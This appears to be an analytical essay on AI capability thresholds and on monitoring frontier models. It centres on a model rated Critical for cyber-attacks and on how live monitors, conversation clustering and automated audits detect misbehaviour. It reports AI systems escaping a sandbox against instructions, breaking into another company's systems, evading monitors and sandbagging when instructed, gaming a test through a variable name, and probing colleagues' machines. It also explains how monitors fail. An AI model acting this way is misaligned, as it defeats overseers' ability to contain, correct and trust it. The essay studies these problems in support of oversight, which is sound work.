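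Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar frameworks. The main differences are which capabilities they name and where they put the safety margin. Google DeepMind's researchers rely on a buffer between the trigger and the danger, and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyber-attacks.

### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's High threshold for biology shows how the steps fit together. The threat is that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the named capability is giving novices meaningful assistance with this. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI had to decide what holds novices back. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives the hypothesis that a main bottleneck is practical laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that scientists acquire at the bench and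 rarely write down. OpenAI tests for this skill with four sets of questions. It set three of the triggers at roughly the score of an expert who beats 80 percent of other experts, and the fourth at the score that experts' most common answers would earn.

| Test | Trigger | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
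| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column, which counts every refusal as a correct answer, is one of the safety margins. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question may still know the answer, so this adjustment gives an upper limit on the error from refusals. On the tacit-knowledge questions, it moves Astra from well below the trigger to well above it. The other margin is OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High as a precaution after it exceeded three of the four triggers, while accepting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

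Two of those three results carry little information. OpenAI suspects that the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are close to saturated, meaning that models already score about as high as the tests can measure. Earlier models also did about as well as Astra on tacit knowledge. If nearly every new model exceeds a trigger, exceeding it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so evaluators learn almost nothing about whether a given model is dangerous.

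A model reaches the Critical threshold for biology if it can help experts develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process alone. OpenAI's tests for this are even more indirect. One asks the model to predict which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, using unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI set a provisional trigger of 0.75 on this test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's best score was 0.45, and it also fell short on the other three tests.

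Proxy tests can go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, and the test didn't specify how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that exactly one would, from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

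OpenAI's cybersecurity category provides the fullest public case of a company reaching its highest threshold. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- **The exploit condition.** Without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **The attack condition.** Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

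On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI based this on test results from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
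|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes training pauses and promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute publishes results on its hardest simulated network |

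The automated tests were the weaker part of the evidence. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards running its own code. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried, but the score may partly reflect memorization. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

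OpenAI also built a test of 22 targets resembling parts of its own internal systems. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which the models could not have memorized.

The strongest evidence came from trials on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and asked it to break into a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to break into the core of the operating system.

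Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware (38 percent), while Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Astra also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

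Whether these results satisfy the exploit condition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's experts tested only two targets, and Irregular's finding seems to be evidence against the condition being met. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra did not meet the condition. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, as a tripwire with a safety margin requires, but the two conditions did not force it to.

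### What the rating changed

After 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, including encryption of its weights and restrictions on its network access. It suspended work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

The longest pauses are harder to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Path to Astra* links this pause to an incident in which another OpenAI model, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the evidence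 about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The incident alone might have caused much of the delay.

Astra reached the public 27 days after the first warning and two days after the confirmation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features and that OpenAI planned to widen access later for people who defend networks. In tests where attackers tried to talk the model into giving prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The other 8.5 percent would have to get past separate software that screens requests and answers.

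The threshold therefore worked as a condition on release. Whether OpenAI met it is a matter of judgment, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, describes it as clearly better than its predecessor but criticizes the sections on safeguards for not stating how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work. The review concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

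### An outside test, three months later

The UK's AI Security Institute later tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the small, weakly defended simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview had broken into by April 2026. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately leave a way in, and the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the design had gone through a security review.

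GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

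The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them a head start. Nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show how the models would do against a security team that was watching. The results are still good evidence for the Critical rating, particularly for the attack condition, because the models had to find their own route through a network that professionals had tried to secure. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

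The institute considers the test already too easy to measure these models' upper limit. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

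### How long did the capability go unrecognised?

OpenAI's announcements do not include the date when Astra first became capable of such attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate the full detection lag. They can see only the last part, in which OpenAI issued a public warning within days of new test results and confirmed the rating 25 days after the warning.

The hidden lag is the time between Astra acquiring the capability in training and the first test that revealed it. OpenAI evidently tests unfinished versions of its models, since some of them found the clue in the protein test. If it ran its hacking tests once a month and they never missed the capability, the hidden lag would average about two weeks. If each test independently had a 70 percent chance of detecting the capability, the average would be about four weeks. Both figures assume monthly testing, but OpenAI has not published its schedule.

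Sol's results suggest the capability was fairly new. Sol broke into one of 22 targets and never got through Zero Energy, so it was probably well below the threshold, and the capability most likely arose between Sol and Astra.

The Hugging Face incident suggests a longer lag, because the model that broke into a real company was not Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI therefore had a model able to do serious unauthorised damage before any model had triggered the highest threshold, although one break-in does not prove that a model meets either Critical condition.

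### The cryptography finding

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which use different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers.

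Neither of OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating mentions this capability. A zero-day is a flaw in a particular piece of software, and the software's maker can usually fix it with an update. A weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, however carefully they wrote their software, and fixing it means replacing the method. An attack built on such a weakness could eventually meet the exploit or attack condition, but discovering the weakness meets neither. The hacking tests in Astra's system card also concentrate on software flaws, reverse engineering and network attacks. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework had no cyber-attack threshold, so it is unlikely to have had one for this capability.

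The companies found the weaknesses anyway, because they test what models can do in cryptography before releasing them. But they had not published a threshold for cryptography, and their published hacking thresholds did not specify what result would be alarming or what should happen next. Whether cryptography was covered therefore depends on whether one counts the companies' tests or only their published thresholds.

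The companies had to decide how to respond case by case. They told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also rescheduled their own systems' switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. A written threshold might have settled some questions in advance, such as whom to tell first. It would not necessarily have made the models safer, since a model that also met the hacking threshold would already have been under strict security.

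Outsiders can't calculate the detection lag here either, because the companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are deliberately withholding the exact timelines. Such secrecy is reasonable when attackers could learn from the details, but it prevents outsiders from checking how quickly a detection system works.

### What the lists leave out

OpenAI's criteria for what to track also limit coverage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for a fixed threshold, because a threshold that nobody can test doesn't commit a company to anything. But it also excludes any danger that no one has yet invented a test for, however severe.

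The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion and reserved Critical for a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. Karnofsky had kept persuasion among his six candidates about four months before OpenAI removed it.

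*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. OpenAI's position is easier to defend for ordinary political messaging, which other institutions can observe and counter, than for the extreme case, where those institutions would need the early warning that a threshold is supposed to give.

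Other thresholds stay on the list but are too vague to apply consistently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the document underspecified and raised the most concern about its cyber thresholds. Astra's mixed results support this concern. Replacing "many hardened systems" with a number of named targets would make the threshold easier to check, but would also let a developer avoid the rating if its model fell one target short. A minimum list of targets that triggers the rating automatically would avoid this if evaluators could still use their judgment when a model falls short of the list.

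Thresholds also treat capabilities separately, although some dangers come from combinations. Astra is Critical in hacking, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. The system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for misbehavior. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught by them. A model that can both break into well-defended systems and hide its plans is more dangerous than one that can do only one of the two, but evasion is not one of the three categories OpenAI tracks.

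OpenAI addresses this combination by requiring safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users. Naming every combination in advance would be impractical, because the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. Companies could more realistically lower the threshold for one capability when a model is strong in another, for example by requiring stricter security for a model that is skilled at hacking and hard to monitor.

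### Tests that underestimate a model

A failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, more time or different tools could bring out abilities that the tests missed. An evaluator who stopped the browser trial after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

Companies can reduce this error by giving models more time and better tools, testing versions without refusal training, and bringing in outside evaluators. They can also act before they have proof, as OpenAI did when it tightened security because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. ExploitBench probably overstated Astra's skill because the model had memorized some of the flaws, and OpenAI found that the grading software for another public benchmark did not reliably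 identify which flaw a model had exploited.

None of these remedies works well against a model that underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to do this, it escaped detection. Astra may never do so on its own initiative, since OpenAI reports that it is generally more obedient than Sol about security restrictions. But if a model convincingly failed every hacking test, a company that treats uncertain cases as dangerous would have no reason to apply that precaution, because the case would not look uncertain.

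### Thresholds that change, and tripwires that nobody obeyed

Critics of tripwires also expect companies to rewrite a threshold once it becomes inconvenient. Some of OpenAI's record supports this view. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, and on 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, it said it would revise the framework. There were also doubts about who would apply the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

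The Astra case went better than the critics would predict. OpenAI described the Critical threshold in the same words on 7 August, when the rating was in doubt, and on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating. The promised revision was meant to extend safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes protections that begin during research.

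Some revision is necessary because tests stop being informative once models master them. For this reason, OpenAI retired both of the automated tests it had used for the High level in hacking. It also replaced two of the three tests for Critical biology, but Astra scored below the triggers on both the old and new tests, so the change did not affect the outcome here. Publishing both sets of results, as OpenAI did, lets outsiders check whether a company switched tests to get a more favorable result. A rule that no revision applies to a model that has already reached a threshold would be a stronger protection.

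An older objection is that developers have passed informal tripwires without stopping. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, was for decades the best-known marker of machine intelligence. Language models now pass versions of it, and development has continued. The usual reply is that the test had no agreed version and no threat model, and that no company had promised to do anything when a machine passed. Karnofsky's if-then commitments are an attempt to supply these missing parts.

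Formal thresholds have done better than informal ones, but the evidence comes largely from one company that wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and stood to gain from the release. OpenAI accepted a delay of several weeks. No one knows whether it would have accepted a year's delay, or whether a competitor with less money would have accepted any delay. The UK institute published its results on Zero Energy three months after the release, too late to influence it.

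### Reporting before stopping

One proposal for improving tripwires is to set two on the same scale, a lower one for reporting a capability and a higher one for stopping work. A needless report does much less harm than a needless pause, so developers can accept many more false alarms at the reporting threshold. If missing a danger does 1,000 units of harm and a needless pause does 250, a developer trying to minimize expected harm should pause once the probability of danger exceeds 20 percent. If a needless report does 10 units of harm and a timely one averts a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, the developer should report once the probability exceeds about 9 percent.

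OpenAI's announcement of 7 August worked much like such a report. In it, OpenAI told governments and the public that it could not rule out a Critical capability, nearly four weeks before it was confident that Astra had one. OpenAI published the announcement by choice, but under a reporting threshold a company would have to give the same notice even if it didn't want to.

The lower threshold has to come early enough to be useful. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that companies should track risks long before they become problems. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, a reporting threshold at half the length of the stopping threshold would give 4.7 months of warning. A sudden jump in capability would shorten that warning. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a developer that tested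 only those two models would have seen both thresholds crossed at once.

Another proposal is to widen coverage by adding hazards to the list after a near miss. The framework of G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, allows this. The cryptography finding would be a natural candidate, because defenders learned of the weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. The companies could now specify which cryptography test results should trigger which responses. The Hugging Face incident damaged another company's security, but it too fell far short of the harm the thresholds are meant to prevent.

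Revising thresholds after near misses gives a fixed-threshold system some of the strengths of open-ended surveillance. In the earlier example, where tripwires caught 42 percent of dangerous capabilities, increasing coverage from 60 to 75 percent would raise that to about 52 percent. The gain depends on someone noticing and recording the near misses, and it applies only to dangers that cause a small accident before a large one.

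## Monitoring model behaviour and usage without a fixed list

A company that runs its own models usually has the first evidence of a near miss, because it holds the records of what its models did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company first tried internally. During one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that step. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour, and the company found it by monitoring the model in use.

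Companies look for unexpected model behaviour and uses in three main ways. Automated monitors check a model's work as it happens. Analysts group users' conversations to see what people are doing with a model. Auditors, who are increasingly AI agents, probe a model for behaviour that nobody predicted. All these methods observe what a model does, so they reveal a capability only when the model uses it.

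### Watching a model at work

OpenAI described a new live monitor on 18 August 2026, prompted partly by the break-in at Hugging Face. It works in four steps:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes) every time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a classifier raises a concern, automated investigators take over. These are AI systems that use progressively more computing power to examine what the model did with its tools, any reasoning it wrote down and the whole sequence of events.
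3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers of detection, from probes of internal activity to a full automated investigation, followed by human responders.

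The stages are necessary because a check at every token has many chances to be wrong. Agents can produce millions of tokens in one session. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in a million and its errors were independent, 63 percent of harmless million-token sessions would contain at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster in particular sessions, which would lower that share, but a more careful check still has to review the flags before they reach a person. The later stages also look at whole sequences, because steps that each seem acceptable can together lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

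OpenAI's pause rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. New York's epidemiologists, by contrast, often waited a day to see whether an ambiguous signal lasted before acting on it. The pause rule is easier to justify when a pause loses some hours of computing and a missed break-in could damage another organisation.

If both 30-minute limits run out, an hour passes between the first flag and the pause, about as long as the long-running model needed to find the flaw in its sandbox. Any delay before the first flag adds to that hour, and the August announcement sets no target for that delay. Carrying out an order to stop should add little, at least for research models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also trains models without an internet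 connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This automatic stop is a kind of tripwire triggered by an event instead of a capability.

A monitor catches only what happens in the sessions it checks, just as tripwire tests find only the capabilities on a list. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test of that earlier system. The two testers, from METR and Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They mainly estimated how much of agents' activity OpenAI monitored and examined whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring, and they found several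 new weaknesses. The August system is mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model to produce output), though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and had not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitored. If the share were half, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total. Unlike a tripwire test, which costs money mainly when evaluators run it on a new model, monitoring costs money for as long as the model is running.

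This system is only partly open-ended. Its investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They can recognise new methods within these categories, which a list of specific tests could not do. But a model that discovered a weakness in widely used cryptography while working on an assigned mathematics problem would not have done any of these things. The monitor might have no reason to raise an alarm, although the discovery could be more dangerous than most break-ins.

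The first layer may be the least open-ended, because developers normally train such classifiers on examples of the behaviour they want to detect. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe that is excellent at detecting cheating may still be useless for detecting a new skill in chemistry.

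### Grouping conversations to find unexpected uses

Monitors of this kind judge one session at a time, whereas Anthropic's Clio, announced in December 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A language model gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio discards groups that include too few users, and another automated check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts can then browse the groups without reading the conversations.

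Clio groups conversations without anyone specifying the groups in advance. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, it reconstructed the distribution of topics with about 94 percent accuracy. On real data, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations did not break Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across the accounts was clearly abuse. Analysts also compared Clio's groups with the output of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged some harmless kinds of conversation, such as requests for help with a CV.

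Clio works much less well for rare uses, and it might never reveal a single skilled attacker. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10 million daily sessions involve a new and dangerous use. A random sample of one million sessions would include one of them on average. If a group needs 20 sessions from different users to pass the privacy filter, the dangerous use has to grow to about 200 sessions a day before analysts can expect to see it. Even if it doubled every week, that would take more than four weeks.

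Anthropic developed a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for models that operate a computer by themselves. A language model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can notice harm that is visible only in aggregate, such as clicks on the same advertisements across thousands of sessions.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for misalignment by starting with unhappy users. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for those where the user's mood worsened. They then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence and grouped the problems by theme. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others.

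Some of the problems were ordinary, such as repeating the same follow-up question in eight consecutive answers. Others did real damage, as when a user gave an ambiguous description of what a spreadsheet macro should delete and ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows without a backup. The judges also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told which faults to expect, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm.

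This is more open-ended than the August monitor, but the signal is better for detecting faulty answers than dangerous capabilities, because someone who gets excellent help with a weapon has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's own examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges picked up the conversation, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", only because the message itself described distress.

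Company threat reports cover the people whom these methods are most likely to miss. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who start with a suspicious account, find others connected to it, ban them all and publish some of what they learn. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation after noticing it. The case was stronger evidence of a capability in real use than a test in a simulated network can give.

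Threat reports, though, cover only the cases that investigators found and chose to publish, so they are a selection, like the famous successes of ProMED-mail. They rarely include the number of false alarms, and they cannot include campaigns that nobody noticed. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish.

### Audits that search a model for surprises

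Auditors can examine a model without waiting for people to use it, by starting conversations with it, putting it in simulated situations and following up anything odd. To measure how well this works, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether auditors who haven't been told what to look for can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025. They trained a model with a hidden objective to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward, even if users would not want it. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the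 result suggests that access matters a great deal. Outside auditors often have only the access the fourth team had.

A few months later, Anthropic reported on AI agents that do the same job. An agent working alone identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. A different agent, which held many short conversations in search of anything unusual, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with so few cases its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

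These figures measure sensitivity. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to run the same agents on models with nothing planted and count how often the agents reported a problem. False alarms are likely because any large model does some odd things, and an auditor told to find a problem will probably report one. In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand what the model is hiding, if anything, so someone has to decide whether a strange result is a dangerous tendency, a harmless quirk or a mistake by the auditor.

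Automated audits also need a starting point. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an agent to play users and tools in simulated situations and a second model to score the results. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The instructions had directed the agents towards that kind of situation, but nobody had predicted the specific mistake. The audit would probably have missed a capability that none of the 111 situations called for.

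### How many cases the monitors catch

Researchers test monitors much as they test outbreak software, by inserting known events. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), an agent receives a main task and, in some runs, a secret side task. The main tasks are software jobs that take a person between two minutes and four hours. A monitor reads the main task and the record of each run, but not the side task, and scores how suspicious the run looks from 0 to 1. METR set the score threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of innocent runs.

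Fixing the false alarm rate in this way allows a fair comparison of monitors, as it did for outbreak algorithms. But a 5 percent rate is far too high for everyday use of a popular model, since it would mean 500,000 false alarms in every 10 million sessions.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used the same 5 percent rate on agent records that human reviewers at METR had labelled. The best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told the models to underperform and then removed those instructions from the models' written reasoning. A model that decided to underperform for its own reasons might leave fewer clues. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the records, which is a practical problem for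 a company that relies on such models as reviewers.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that known error rates can cancel out in an average. If a monitor flags a share f of all runs, with sensitivity s and false alarm rate q, the true share of bad runs is:

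π = (f − q) / (s − q)

If a monitor catches 80 percent of bad runs, wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones, and flags 8.75 percent of runs overall, we can estimate that 5 percent of runs are bad. This estimate is correct even though more than half of the flags are false. It is less reliable when misbehaviour is rare. If only 0.1 percent of runs are bad and the real false alarm rate is 5.1 percent instead of the assumed 5 percent, the estimate is more than twice the right answer. This method can show that cheating is becoming more common, but not that the first dangerous session has just occurred.

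After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session, can pause it, and prompts the user to look more closely. The company then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and missed only low-severity ones.

OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether sensitivity rose from 20 to 40 percent or from 50 to 95. The replays were also inexact, because a model does not behave identically each time and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation perfectly. OpenAI had used these kinds of failure to design the safeguards, so the study mainly measured sensitivity to problems the company already knew about.

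The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both actions could have done more harm if they had worked, so they look more like near misses than trivial errors. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected one.

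A similar problem affects OpenAI's estimate of how the current system would have handled the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI concluded that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew the outcome of the case when it made the estimate.

| System or test | False alarm rate | Share of real cases caught |
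|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multistage monitor, as announced in August 2026 | not given | not given |
| OpenAI's monitor for long sessions, July 2026 | not given | more than before, no figure |
| Sheahan's AI judges | not given separately | not given separately |
| Hall and Thompson's best AI auditors | 5%, chosen by the researchers | nearly all reward hacking, about 80% of sandbagging |

Sheahan compared judges by a score that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real problems found. GPT-5 scored higher than o3, and o3 scored higher than o1. GPT-5 also judged severity more accurately. The test set contained a much higher share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so the scores don't measure how many alarms would be false in practice.

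Companies find it harder to measure what a monitor misses on real traffic. In March 2026, OpenAI described an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents and, according to IT Brief UK, admitted that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems that monitor missed. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, but employees report only what they notice. Companies therefore also insert artificial records of harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags. As with simulated outbreaks, this tests only for harmful actions that the designers have thought of.

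Outside evaluators could at least check the companies' figures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for such evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally, would detect a model operating there without permission, and are themselves trustworthy. The last claim matters because companies often build monitors from their own models, and a monitor that shares its training with the model it watches may share its blind spots.

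### Who reads the alarms

Automation reduces the number of alarms that reach people, but the remaining ones can still take a lot of staff time. Suppose each top-priority alarm occupies six people for half an hour. One alarm a day would take three hours of staff time, while 50 would take 150 hours, or the full working day of about 19 people. The company would also have to pause some work whenever staff could not resolve an alarm in time. Staff who spend most of their time on false alarms may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

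The monitor for long sessions shifts some of this work to users, who decide whether to let a paused session continue. Users know what they asked for, so they can often recognise a false alarm faster than a security team. But they also want their results, which gives them a reason to let the session continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Without published rates, outsiders cannot tell how much sensitivity, if any, the company gave up to reduce interruptions.

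### What monitoring reveals about users

Monitoring internal agents mostly exposes the work of a company's own staff, although the records may contain passwords or confidential code. OpenAI's March monitor showed people only the sessions it had flagged. Monitoring customers is more sensitive, because they tell chatbots about their health, relationships and jobs. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. This approach could miss a problem that mainly affects other users.

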